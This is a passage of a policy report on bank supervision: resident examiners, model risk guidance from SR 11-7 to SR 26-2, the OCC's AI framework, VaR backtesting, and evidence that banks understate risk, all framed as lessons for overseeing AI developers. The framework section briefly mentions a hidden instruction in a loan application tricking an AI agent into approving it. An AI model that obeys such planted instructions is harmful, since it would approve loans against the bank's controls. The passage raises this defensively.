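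Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, found that after their regulator's local office closed, banks paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, also found more lending and risk-taking after closures, followed by larger loan losses and more bank failures in the 2008–09 crisis. Their analysis suggests that nearby supervisors make banks set money aside for bad loans sooner and restrain large cash payouts.

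In these studies, closeness seems to have helped on balance. But the OCC's field offices mainly supervised smaller banks, while dedicated teams supervised the largest ones. A supervisor in the same town is also less close to a bank than one who works inside it. And when an office closes, the bank's new examiners may know less about its history as well as having further to travel. Both studies attribute part of the effect to proximity, but a regulator could preserve some of that knowledge by keeping the same examiners assigned to the bank, even from further away.

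Bonfim and co-authors studied inspections that definitely took place inside banks. Central Banking's *Tough inspections help cut zombie lending, paper finds* reported that inspectors examined the loan books of several Portuguese banks in 2012 and 2013, after Portugal's bailout. The study focused on "zombie" firms, which survive only because a bank keeps renewing loans they cannot repay. The bank has a reason to renew them, since admitting that a loan is bad means reporting a loss.

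Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues found in *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* that banks became 20% less likely to refinance zombie firms after an inspection. An earlier version of the paper put the effect at up to 9 percentage points, which is compatible with the 20% figure, since a fall from 45% to 36%, for example, is both 9 points and a fifth. The inspectors probably forced the banks to recognise the losses, after which the banks had nothing left to hide. But Degryse, Bonfim and colleagues found that the banks changed their lending only in the sectors the inspectors had examined, so they had not become more candid in general.

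These inspectors went on site but were not residents, and the study compares inspection with no inspection. An equally thorough review of the same loan files from an office across town might have had the same effect. None of the five studies compares a resident team at one of the largest American banks with an equally large team working elsewhere. The studies support the idea, relevant to AI developers, that attention from competent outsiders makes a firm more careful, but they are much weaker evidence for putting those outsiders in the firm's building.

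### Remedies and the faults they address

Supervisors have tried to keep the benefits of working close to banks while limiting the harm. Each remedy addresses a particular problem, and most have a drawback or leave an obvious gap.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating examiners between banks | Growing too familiar with one bank's managers | New examiners must learn the bank from scratch |
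| Cooling-off periods before an examiner can join a bank | Leniency in the hope of a job | Strict limits may deter good recruits |
| Offices away from the bank | Adopting the bankers' outlook and losing touch with other examiners | Fewer informal conversations at the bank |
| Horizontal reviews | Having no other bank to compare with | Less use against a mistake that every bank makes |
| Overlapping agencies | Leniency or blind spots at one agency | Each agency may leave a problem to the other |
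| Written records of decisions | Quietly dropping a finding | People may speak less freely |

The clearest official challenge to resident examiners came in 2013, from a review that the OCC had requested. A former International Monetary Fund official led the reviewers, who were current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, countries whose large banks had come through the crisis well. Their report, published by the OCC (2013), recommended moving examiners out of the banks and into shared OCC offices wherever practicable, and continuing the resident programme only "on a much smaller scale".

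The reviewers accepted that resident examiners had easier access to managers and computer systems. But examiners who worked inside one bank talked too little to examiners at other banks, and the OCC could not easily share its scarce specialists among banks. Moving examiners out would also make the agency look more independent. Another complaint was that some examiners had spent many years on the same bank and might "get stale", becoming too friendly with its middle managers. Without experience elsewhere, they might assume that the bank's controls were good enough. Moving them to an outside office would not solve this problem, because they could still spend 15 years on the same bank.

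The OCC (2014) promised to reduce the number of examiners on site over time, partly by enlarging a central group of "lead experts" and other specialists from 21 people to 100. This group would compare risks across banks and run horizontal reviews. The OCC also planned to move large-bank examiners to a different bank every five years in cities with more than one.

The follow-up review by the OCC (2016) found that most examiners assigned to individual large banks still worked on the banks' premises. More large-bank staff worked in OCC offices than before, but mainly because of the new specialist group. About a year later the head of the OCC, Joseph Otting, abandoned the plan to move examiners out of the banks, calling it impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. So the OCC never made the change that might have shown whether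 its large-bank teams did better or worse off-site.

The specialist group fared better. Staff across the agency called it a success, and the reviewers thought it had helped the OCC compare banks and spot risks common to several of them. They also judged that supervision of large and midsize banks had become more effective since 2013. Their opinion deserves some weight because they had run this kind of supervision themselves. But three of the five had been on the 2013 team, so they were partly assessing the results of their own advice. The reviewers relied on documents and a week of meetings, and did not measure whether examiners were catching more problems or banks were losing less money.

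Rotation was weaker in practice than it sounded. The follow-up review found that the OCC's new policy let examiners change jobs within a bank's team but did not require them to change banks. GAO found a similar gap two years later. Examiners-in-charge had to move to another bank every five years, but the leaders of the smaller teams beneath them had to change only positions, and only every ten years. A team leader could spend ten years on a bank's credit risk and another ten on its asset management business without leaving the bank.

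Cooling-off periods are meant to keep examiners from favoring a bank in the hope of a job there, a temptation that private evaluators of AI developers may also face. Under 12 U.S.C. § 1820(k), a senior examiner of a bank generally cannot accept pay from it for a year after leaving the agency. The rule still allows the examiner to join the bank after that year, or a competitor sooner. An agency can also reread the files of examiners who leave for the industry, but only if it knows where they went. GAO found that the FDIC had no process for collecting this information, according to RegReport's *Report outlines risks of 'regulatory capture'* (2020).

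Overlapping agencies should make capture harder, because a bank that has won over its OCC team still has to deal with the Fed. But the overlap can also give each agency an excuse to wait. In one of the examinations in which an MRA disappeared, according to the OCC's papers, the bank had started to fix the problem itself and another federal regulator planned to look at it later that year. That may have been a sensible way to avoid duplicating work or a convenient reason to spare the bank a formal finding, but the OCC's team did not record which.

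## Model risk guidance, from SR 11-7 in 2011 to its replacement in 2026

American examiners leave most of the checking of a bank's models to the bank itself, as they do with its other risks, no matter how close to the bank they work. The bank's staff validate the models, which means checking that they perform as intended and finding their limits. Examiners then judge whether the bank does this well.

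For 15 years, the main guidance on how banks should manage model risk was SR 11-7, a supervision and regulation letter that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. People who want bank-style oversight of AI developers often cite it, but on 17 April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC replaced it with SR 26-2, which is shorter and weaker and does not cover generative AI.

### From validation to model risk

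The OCC issued *Risk Modeling* (2000), a bulletin on model validation, in response to mistakes it had seen at banks. Managers had relied on wrong estimates of prices or exposures, or had read too much into a model's results, which had damaged their banks' profits and reputations. In many more cases, banks had misused models and escaped large losses only by luck.

The bulletin described three ways to check a bank model: an independent review of its logic, a comparison with other models, and a comparison of its predictions with what later happens. The OCC wanted banks to apply these checks separately to the input data, the calculation, and the reports, because an error in any of them can make the result useless. It also wanted internal audit, the department that checks a bank's own controls, to confirm that validators had approved every model before it went into use.

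The OCC had noticed that staff could use a model to hide things from senior managers. A small change in the assumed volatility of interest rates can shrink a bank's estimated exposure or raise the estimated value of a derivative, and senior managers are unlikely to spot it. The bulletin therefore recommended an independent review of every change to a model. It also warned that managing risk with unvalidated models was "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice", which could justify a formal order.

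The OCC suggested comparing a model's results with market prices, which it called the "True Model". This advice later failed for many mortgage securities in the crisis that began in 2007, because they barely traded and so had no reliable prices.

Banks were already responsible for validating their models. Slides from a 2006 OCC workshop, *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models*, described validation as "done by the bank" and not a "pass-fail" test. John Dugan, then head of the OCC, said that examiners made the final judgement on a bank's use of models, working closely with the agency's quantitative experts (OCC, 2006).

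The 2011 guidance replaced the bulletin and went beyond validation to cover how banks build, use and govern their models. The Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote it together, and the Federal Reserve applied it to every banking organisation it supervised, allowing for differences in size and complexity. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

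The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), attached to SR 11-7, defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition was broad enough to include methods that relied on expert judgement, as long as they produced a number.

The agencies saw two main sources of model risk. A model may contain errors, or a bank may use a sound model for a purpose it does not suit. For example, a formula that predicts defaults accurately among salaried homeowners may do badly with self-employed tenants, even if its code contains no mistakes.

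Each bank was to keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. Each entry would give the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it and the dates of its validations. The inventory lets examiners ask about models they would otherwise not know existed. A complete list also helps the bank notice when several models rely on the same doubtful assumption, such as one about house prices.

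The guidance's central principle was effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. The agencies suggested separating reviewers from a model's developers and tying reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews. They would accept as evidence of a reviewer's influence "a pattern of actual instances" in which the bank had changed a model, or its use of one, after validation. They put less trust in a model's users, because users seldom question a result that works in their favour, such as an overstated trading profit.

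Validation had three core elements:

- **Conceptual soundness.** The validator asks whether the design, data and assumptions make sense for the intended use.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** Staff check that the model still runs as designed and still suits current customers and markets. They also compare it with other models, a step called benchmarking, and study cases in which employees overrode its results.
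- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares the model's estimates with what actually happened. Backtesting, which banks also use on their trading models, is one form of this.

Banks were to review every model at least once a year, though the review could simply confirm that earlier validation still held. If validation revealed serious faults, the bank was to stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until the faults were fixed.

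### A credit model worked through

Suppose a bank has made 40,000 personal loans of $10,000 each. It uses a model to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, based on their income, debts and repayment record. The average estimate is 3%, so the bank expects 1,200 defaults. It loses $6,000 on a typical default, for an expected loss of $7.2 million. The bank uses these estimates to set interest rates and decide how much money to set aside.

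The developer records her data, her choices and the limits she knows about. She fitted the model to 70,000 older loans and tested it on another 30,000, for which it predicted 900 defaults and 915 occurred. This result is good, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 30,000 loans came from the same years and the same kinds of borrowers as the other 70,000. Under the 2011 guidance, such a test could not replace backtesting, which uses data from a period not used to build the model.

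The validator works in another department and had no part in building the model. He starts with conceptual soundness and finds that all 100,000 older loans came through the bank's branches, but 16,000 of the current loans came through a new website. People who borrow online may be riskier, perhaps because other lenders have already refused them.

He then benchmarks the model against a credit bureau's score. Both predict 720 defaults on the branch loans. On the online loans, the bank's model predicts 480 defaults and the bureau's score predicts 720. The bureau's score could be wrong, since a benchmark is only another prediction, but the two predictions differ only on the loans for which the bank's model has no data of its own.

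So the validator approves the model for branch loans only. For online loans, he tells the bank to use the higher figure until it has a year of results. That would raise the total forecast to 1,440 defaults and $8.64 million in losses. The head of consumer lending objects that the change would make online loans too expensive. She gets a six-month exception, which the 2011 guidance allowed if it was temporary and had limits. Nobody ends the exception when the six months are up.

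Monitoring gives the bank another chance to act when it shows, halfway through the year, that online borrowers are late with payments twice as often as branch borrowers. Late payments are not yet defaults, but the guidance recommended using "early warning" signs of this kind for models whose forecasts take a long time to test. The lending department receives the figures and keeps lending as before.

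At the end of the year, the bank can compare both forecasts with the results.

| Loans | Number | Model's forecast of defaults | Validator's forecast | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 24,000 | 720 | 720 | 744 |
| Online | 16,000 | 480 | 720 | 816 |
| Total | 40,000 | 1,200 | 1,440 | 1,560 |

The bank has lost $9.36 million, $2.16 million more than it expected. Some difference between forecast and outcome is normal, so the validator checks whether chance could explain this one. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation of branch defaults is √(24,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 26, so the 24 extra branch defaults are well within the normal range. For online loans, the standard deviation is about 22, and the 336 extra defaults are far too many for chance to explain.

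The calculation understates the range of possible outcomes because it treats defaults as independent, when a recession can push thousands of borrowers into default together. But a recession would probably have hurt branch borrowers too, and they defaulted at almost the predicted rate. It is more likely that the model does not work for online customers, as the validator suspected.

Under SR 11-7, internal audit's job was to judge whether the bank's whole system for managing model risk worked, not to repeat his calculations. The auditor compares the inventory with the lending department's practice and finds that the department is using the model for online loans, although the inventory restricts it to branch loans. She traces this to the expired exception and reports it to the board.

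The examiner arrives last and works mostly from the others' inventory, validation report, exception and audit findings. An OCC quantitative specialist may help her with the statistics, but nobody at the OCC certifies the 3% estimate. Stricter rules apply to some models that banks use to calculate their required capital. She mainly wants to know why the bank ignored a warning that turned out to be right. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook that the agency withdrew in April 2026, told examiners to evaluate how managers used backtesting results and whether they considered rebuilding a model in response. At this bank, the validator had the expertise and independence needed for effective challenge, but too little standing.

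This division of labour lets a small team of examiners cover many models, but it also makes them depend on the bank's validators. If the validator had never noticed the website, his report would have looked just as thorough, and an examiner who read only that report would probably have missed the problem too. She would have had a better chance of finding it in a horizontal review.

Some models are also hard to test against outcomes. Banks use models to flag transactions that might involve money laundering, but nobody knows how many suspicious transactions there are. The OCC's handbook described a partial solution in which staff examine a sample of the transactions that the model did not flag. If they find four suspicious ones among 2,000, they can estimate that about 0.2% of all unflagged transactions are suspicious. The estimate depends on how well the staff can recognise money laundering.

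### How binding SR 11-7 was

SR 11-7 was guidance, and the Fed maintained that such letters did not bind any bank. Banks still had reason to take it seriously because it came from the supervisors who rated them. It was also firmly worded, stating that "all banks should ensure" their internal policies were consistent with its principles and with "supervisory expectations".

In 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked GAO whether SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The act requires federal agencies to submit each new rule to both houses of Congress before it takes effect, and gives Congress a fast way to overturn it. GAO concluded in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) that SR 11-7 was a rule and that the Fed, which had never submitted it to Congress, should have done so.

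GAO accepted that the guidance was non-binding but found that the Congressional Review Act still applied, because the act also covers guidance and policy statements. The act exempts rules about an agency's own procedures, but only if they do not substantially affect outsiders, and GAO found that SR 11-7 could lead banks to change how they ran their businesses. The guidance stayed in place for more than six years after the opinion. However, the opinion supported banks' broader complaint that agencies were using supervision to get the effect of a rule without going through the rulemaking process.

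### What changed in April 2026

The OCC had begun to loosen its approach six months earlier. In October 2025 it announced that it would no longer give community banks negative feedback solely because of how often or how widely they validated their models (ABA Banking Journal, *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks*, 2025). It also clarified that these banks, which it defines as those with less than $30 billion in assets, did not have to validate their models every year.

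The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three elements of validation but changes much of the surrounding guidance. The new guidance for all three agencies is 12 pages long, compared with 21 for the old text.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All, with allowance for size and use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
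| Definition of a model | A quantitative method based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Only a "complex" method; no simple arithmetic, and no rule-based software without such theory behind it |
| Model risk | "Adverse consequences", including harm to reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
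| Use before validation | If validation is not feasible, with the gap on record and other controls in place | Possible for reasons such as urgent business need, with extra controls |
| Independence | Validators should generally not build or use the model | Rigour matters more than organisational structure, though challengers still need "sufficient independence" |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one for the whole firm | "Common industry practice" |
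| Internal audit | Should assess the whole system | Similar role, at banks that use audit for this |
| Board of directors | Ultimately responsible for the system | No separate duties |
| Non-compliance | Banks should ensure that their policies are consistent with the guidance | "Will not result in supervisory criticism" |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Excluded |

The $30 billion threshold makes little difference to the banks with dedicated examination teams, which are all far above it. The agencies say the guidance may still be relevant to a bank below the threshold if it relies heavily on complex models or goes beyond traditional community banking.

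The narrower definition could matter more at large banks. The credit model in the example is still a model, because it rests on statistics. A simple rule that refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income may not be a model, and a spreadsheet that multiplies default rates by loan balances is not. Leaving these out spares validators some tedious work, but a wrong spreadsheet cell can cost a bank as much as a wrong statistical assumption, and SR 11-7 had singled out spreadsheets as "particularly prone to model risk".

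The most quoted sentence in the new guidance states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This is less of a change than it seems, because regulations cited in the sentence's footnote have barred examiners since 2021 from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. Examiners could still treat poor control of models as unsafe in itself, and point to guidance for examples of good practice. The footnote preserves part of this power by letting the agencies act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

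An examiner's options now depend less on SR 26-2 than on the OCC and FDIC's August 2026 rule on MRAs. The bank in the example let an exception lapse and ignored its own validator, which is bad practice, but an unexpected loss of $2.16 million would hardly be material to a bank with $100 billion in assets. Unless the examiner could link the failure to a larger threat or a violation of law, she could make only a supervisory observation. If the same model covered $40 billion of loans instead of $400 million, the unexpected loss would be $216 million, and she would have a much better case for an MRA.

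In footnote 3, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving." Generative AI produces text, images or code, while agentic AI takes actions, such as sending a payment, with limited human involvement. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications.

The OCC's 2021 handbook had taken the opposite approach, advising banks to manage an AI system according to the risk of the work it did, whether or not it counted as a model. Footnote 3 keeps a little of this idea, since the agencies still expect a bank's general risk management to determine the right controls for tools that the guidance does not cover. The result is still odd, because if the bank in the example replaced its credit model with an AI agent that read applications and approved loans, the model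 guidance would no longer apply, even though the new system would be less predictable and have more power.

### The OCC's framework for AI in banks

In April 2026 the agencies said they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. On 4 November the OCC filled part of the gap in AI guidance with Bulletin 2026-54, "Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework". Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14434 requires the federal government to call AI "Super Intelligence". The framework is a guide for OCC examiners and focuses on generative and agentic AI.

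The OCC ranks each use of AI by its possible consequences instead of its technical sophistication. Its examiners may consider how serious a wrong decision would be, whether the bank could reverse it, how it would affect customers or finances, how independently the system acts, how sensitive its data are, whether anyone can explain its output, and where the system came from. According to the National Law Review, the OCC gives the example that a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees write drafts.

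The lowest of the four tiers, Tier 4, is for tools under full human control that expose no sensitive data. Tier 1 is for systems that act with significant autonomy and could seriously affect customers or the bank's finances. The drafting assistant would probably belong in Tier 4, while an agent that approved loans without human review would probably belong in or near Tier 1. The tiers are illustrative, and the OCC has not set a scoring formula or assigned particular controls to each one.

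The framework also groups 16 topics for examiners under six "pillars". The loan agent shows what they cover:

- **Purpose.** Which loans may the agent approve, and when must it pass a case to an employee?
- **Risk.** What happens to a customer it wrongly refuses, and can the bank put the mistake right?
- **Control.** What protects customers' data, and can a hidden instruction in an application trick the agent into approving it?
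- **Oversight.** Which executive answers for the agent, and does the board hear about its failures?
- **Resilience.** Can the bank switch the agent off and keep lending without it?
- **Assurance.** What evidence is there that these protections work, from testing, audits or independent challenge?

The OCC is sceptical of human review that is only a formality. An employee who must approve 600 of an AI agent's decisions in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. The framework calls for assessing whether reviewers have the time, information, expertise and authority to stop a bad decision.

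The OCC also warns that validating an AI agent at a single point in time may be insufficient, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). A bank's credit model gives the same answer each time it receives the same application, but an AI loan agent might approve that application seven times out of ten. The agent's behaviour may also change after validation if the supplier updates the underlying AI model. A bank might have to repeat its tests after every update and keep records that let it reconstruct what the agent did and why.

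None of this is binding. According to Sheppard's *OCC Issues Examiner Framework For Banks’ Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the OCC treats the framework as a resource for examiners and does not expect banks to measure themselves against it. But Jones Day noted that examiners may refer to the framework in upcoming examinations, and a bank that knows what its examiner will ask has good reason to prepare answers. GAO reasoned that SR 11-7 could change what banks do even though it was non-binding, and the same may well be true of the framework.

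The framework does not cover the Fed's examiners, but state regulators have a similar one. In September 2026, their association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, issued a framework for examining financial institutions' use of AI, according to Steptoe.

### Arguments over the looser guidance

The agencies and the banks defend the April 2026 changes mainly as a way to ease the burden on banks. The OCC (2026) presented them as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" and concentrate examinations on real risks. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, called the new guidance "necessary, practical and actionable".

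Reviewing models can be expensive. If a bank has 1,000 models and each takes one person two weeks a year to review, the bank needs more than 40 people for the reviews alone. Many of those models may have little effect on the bank's finances, and reviewing them takes time away from the model that could cause the bank to fail. The OCC admitted in 2000, even as it urged banks to validate more, that validation could be costly, especially for small banks.

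Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies*, a law firm's review of the wider changes in bank supervision, adds that examinations had often become a "check-the-box" exercise. This is plausible for models, because an examiner can confirm that a validation report exists much more easily than she can judge its quality. A fixed yearly schedule could encourage banks to produce reports mainly to satisfy examiners.

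Another argument is about fairness, and GAO's opinion strengthens it. If regulators want to require banks to validate their models, they can propose a rule, invite comments and submit it to Congress. SR 11-7 let them press banks to change without taking any of these steps.

Critics are most concerned about AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that the agencies have left bankers to work out the risks of AI, and especially of agents, for themselves. It cites a finding that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Few people used generative AI in 2021, and the figure covers the whole economy, so it is weak evidence about the danger to banks. The complaint itself was reasonable in April, but the OCC's framework has since answered part of it. The framework describes what examiners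 will look at, but doesn't specify what level of control is enough.

A more serious objection is that weaker supervision may also weaken a bank's own checks, because validators get part of their influence from the regulator. In the example, the validator was right but lost to a manager who brought in revenue. Under the old guidance, he could have warned her that examiners would ask why the bank had ignored him and might require it to explain itself. He can still say so, but she can now reply that examiners are unlikely to act unless the sums are large.

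The agencies observed in 2011 that estimates of risk tend to become too optimistic when the economy is doing well. Examiners will also find it hardest in those years to show that a bad model is likely to cause material harm. The agencies have lost experienced examiners through staff cuts, according to Mondaq, so fewer people can make a difficult case.

The looser approach seems sensible for small banks with simple models. It is harder to justify for the largest banks, which can afford good validators and whose mistakes can hurt many other people. But there is little evidence either way. SR 11-7 applied to all the Fed's banks from the same date, so researchers have no obvious comparison group for estimating the losses it prevented. SR 26-2 may be easier to study, because researchers could compare banks just above $30 billion in assets with banks just below. They would still have to separate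 its effects from those of the other rules that the OCC has relaxed for banks below that threshold.

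## Checking capital models: backtests, inspections and stress tests

A bank has good reason to want its lending model to be accurate, because it loses money on loans it prices too low. But when a model also determines how much capital the law requires the bank to hold, a low estimate of risk saves the bank money immediately, while the harm from an error comes later, if at all, and falls partly on other people. Supervisors have responded by comparing the models' forecasts with results, inspecting models inside the banks, and running models of their own.

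### How a lower estimate frees capital

Most capital rules follow standards from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors. These standards take effect when countries adopt them. The rules set a bank's required capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, the sum of its assets after each is multiplied by a weight for its riskiness. Under the first Basel agreement, of 1988, an ordinary business loan had a weight of 100% and the basic requirement was 8%, so a $100 loan required $8 of capital. A loan to a financially weak company required no more capital than a loan to a strong one but earned more interest, which encouraged banks to take risks.

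The second agreement, Basel II, let banks use their own models if their supervisors approved. The bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula in the rules turns the estimate into a weight. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of business loans with an average weight of 60%. Its risk-weighted assets are $6 billion, so it needs $480 million of capital. If a new model lowers the average weight to 50%, it needs $400 million for the same loans. It can pay the other $80 million to its shareholders or use it to support another $2 billion of similar loans.

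Banks usually want to hold less capital than the public would like. Deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue make depositors and lenders worry less about a bank's risks, so the bank can borrow cheaply. If it fails because its risk estimates were too low, the insurer or the taxpayer may bear some of the loss. An AI developer has no capital requirement to reduce, but it may have its own reasons to want a reassuring test result.

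A bank can get a lower number from its capital model without falsifying anything. An analyst can leave a recession out of the data on the grounds that the economy has changed since, and another analyst might honestly agree. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) reports that many banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters between them, so analysts have many such choices to make and supervisors have many to check.

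### Value at risk and the Basel backtest

The estimate that sets required capital for trading portfolios has traditionally been value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated small share of days. The 99% VaR is the smallest amount that tomorrow's loss has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. If daily results are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, or $23.3 million for a portfolio with a standard deviation of $10 million. VaR does not measure how much the bank could lose on the remaining 1% of days.

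*Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, 1996) sets out how supervisors should check these estimates. The bank compares each day's VaR with the next day's trading result and counts the exceptions, days when it lost more than its VaR. Over about 250 trading days, an accurate 99% model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

Too many exceptions raise the multiplier used to set a bank's capital requirement. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) explains that the bank converts its one-day VaR to a ten-day figure, typically by multiplying it by the square root of 10. Its capital requirement is normally its average ten-day VaR over the past 60 days times a multiplier of at least 3. The portfolio in the example has a ten-day VaR of about $74 million, so it would need $221 million of capital at a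 multiplier of 3 and $295 million at the maximum of 4.

An accurate model can have many exceptions in a year by chance, so the Committee calculated how often this would happen. If exceptions are independent, the probability that an accurate model has exactly k exceptions in 250 days is C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k), where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days from 250. For an inaccurate model with a true exception rate of p, the formula uses p instead of 0.01 and 1 − p instead of 0.99. The table shows the Committee's three zones and the probability that different models fall in each.

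| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Accurate model (1% of days) | Twice as many exceptions (2%) | Three times as many (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.40 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | Under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the rate it should has a 44% chance of falling in the green zone, where the bank faces no penalty. The Committee could have caught more bad models by starting the yellow zone at three exceptions, but an accurate model would then have had a 46% chance of falling outside the green zone. The Committee acknowledged that no single threshold could avoid both kinds of mistake, so it chose three zones.

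If results are normally distributed, a VaR only about 12% too low is enough to double the rate of exceptions. Suppose a bank always understates its VaR by that amount and its supervisor applies every increase in the multiplier. Its multiplier would average about 3.32, compared with 3.05 for an honest bank, which also has too many exceptions in some years by chance. The higher multiplier makes up for most of the understatement, but the bank still holds about 4% less capital on average than it would with an accurate model. It also gets the saving immediately, while the multiplier rises only after enough exceptions, by which time raising capital may be easier.

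In the yellow zone, the Committee put the burden on the bank to prove that its model was "fundamentally sound". The bank should explain every exception, and it can help its case by running separate backtests for each part of its trading business. These might reveal, for example, that an overseas office has been reporting its positions incorrectly. That would be a serious fault in the bank's system, whereas unexpected market volatility might cause exceptions in nearly every bank's model. In the red zone, the supervisor should raise the multiplier almost automatically, and may bar a bank from using a badly flawed model to calculate capital.

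A backtest's outcome also depends on which measure of profit or loss the bank uses. Fees from customers can turn a losing day into a profitable one and hide an exception, while trades made during the day can cause a loss that the model was not designed to predict. The Committee therefore urged banks to develop two tests, one using the actual profit or loss and the other using what the bank would have made or lost if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged.

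Backtests give supervisors evidence that does not depend on the bank's own judgment, because market prices determine what the bank's positions are worth. This works best for instruments that trade often. But backtests can only assess a model's forecasts after the outcomes are known, and a year of calm markets gives little information about how the model will perform in a crisis.

The current Basel standard, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), keeps the test with small changes. It bases capital on expected shortfall, an average of the worst losses, instead of VaR, but still counts VaR exceptions over 250 days and uses the same three ranges. The middle range is called amber, and the multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2, so the largest penalty is still a one-third increase. In the United States, the agencies proposed changes to capital requirements on 19 March 2026, according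 to Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog. The American rules in force at the time still used a multiplier from 3 to 4.

### Evidence that banks shade their estimates

Backtests are needed because a bank might understate its risk. Economists have looked for signs that banks do this, and the best German evidence comes from the phased introduction of Basel II. When Germany began introducing the rules in 2007, 45 of the 1,603 banks in Behn and colleagues' sample chose to use their own models for loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each of the 45 had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements did not. The banks reported default probabilities for both groups of loans.

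Many companies borrowed from more than one of these banks. A company might have one loan from a bank that already used its model to set capital for such loans, and another from a bank still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the probability that the company would default in the next year, so their estimates should have been similar. Behn and colleagues found that, for the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's required capital. For a typical company, that reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

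The lower estimates understated the risk. Between 2008 and 2012, the average estimate was 1.8% for loans under the new approach and 2.6% for the rest, but the loans under the new approach defaulted more often. In every year, more of them defaulted than the banks had predicted. A recession could explain this in 2008 and 2009, but not in the recovery that followed. The banks also charged these borrowers higher interest rates, which suggests that somebody at the banks knew the loans were risky. Behn and colleagues roughly calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the required capital for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

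The approved models ranked borrowers from safe to risky better than the unapproved ones did, but they underestimated the overall level of risk. A supervisor who checked only the ranking would have thought the models were good. Banks had to update a model if its estimates did not match actual defaults, but the gap persisted for five years despite this rule.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. When a bank moved to the new approach, the estimates for its existing loans did not suddenly fall. The gap was larger for loans made after the reform than for those made shortly before it. This fits Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. The gap was also larger at banks with less spare capital, which had the most to gain.

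Trading books allow a sharper test, because an accurate 99% VaR should produce exceptions at the same rate whether a bank takes large risks or small ones. Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly reports from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks for 2002 to 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so each bank should have averaged 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. The overall average of 0.54 was close to the expected rate only because these periods offset each other. UBS had 25 exceptions in a single quarter.

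Begley and colleagues estimate that a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's ratio of equity to assets led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, after allowing for differences between banks and for events that affected all of them. Under some simplifying assumptions, this means that the bank understated its VaR by about 20%. If results are normally distributed, a model with that error has about three times as many exceptions as it should, but would still finish in the green zone about one year in eight.

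A more innocent explanation is that some banks had bad models, which reduced their capital and then produced exceptions. To distinguish between the two explanations, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the threshold for the yellow zone. A bank with up to three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay in the green zone if it reports honestly. A bank with four or more expects extra scrutiny anyway, so it has less reason to be careful. One more exception is unlikely to mean that a bank's model is much worse. Yet in the next quarter, banks just above the threshold averaged about 2.5 exceptions, compared with 0.5 for banks just below it.

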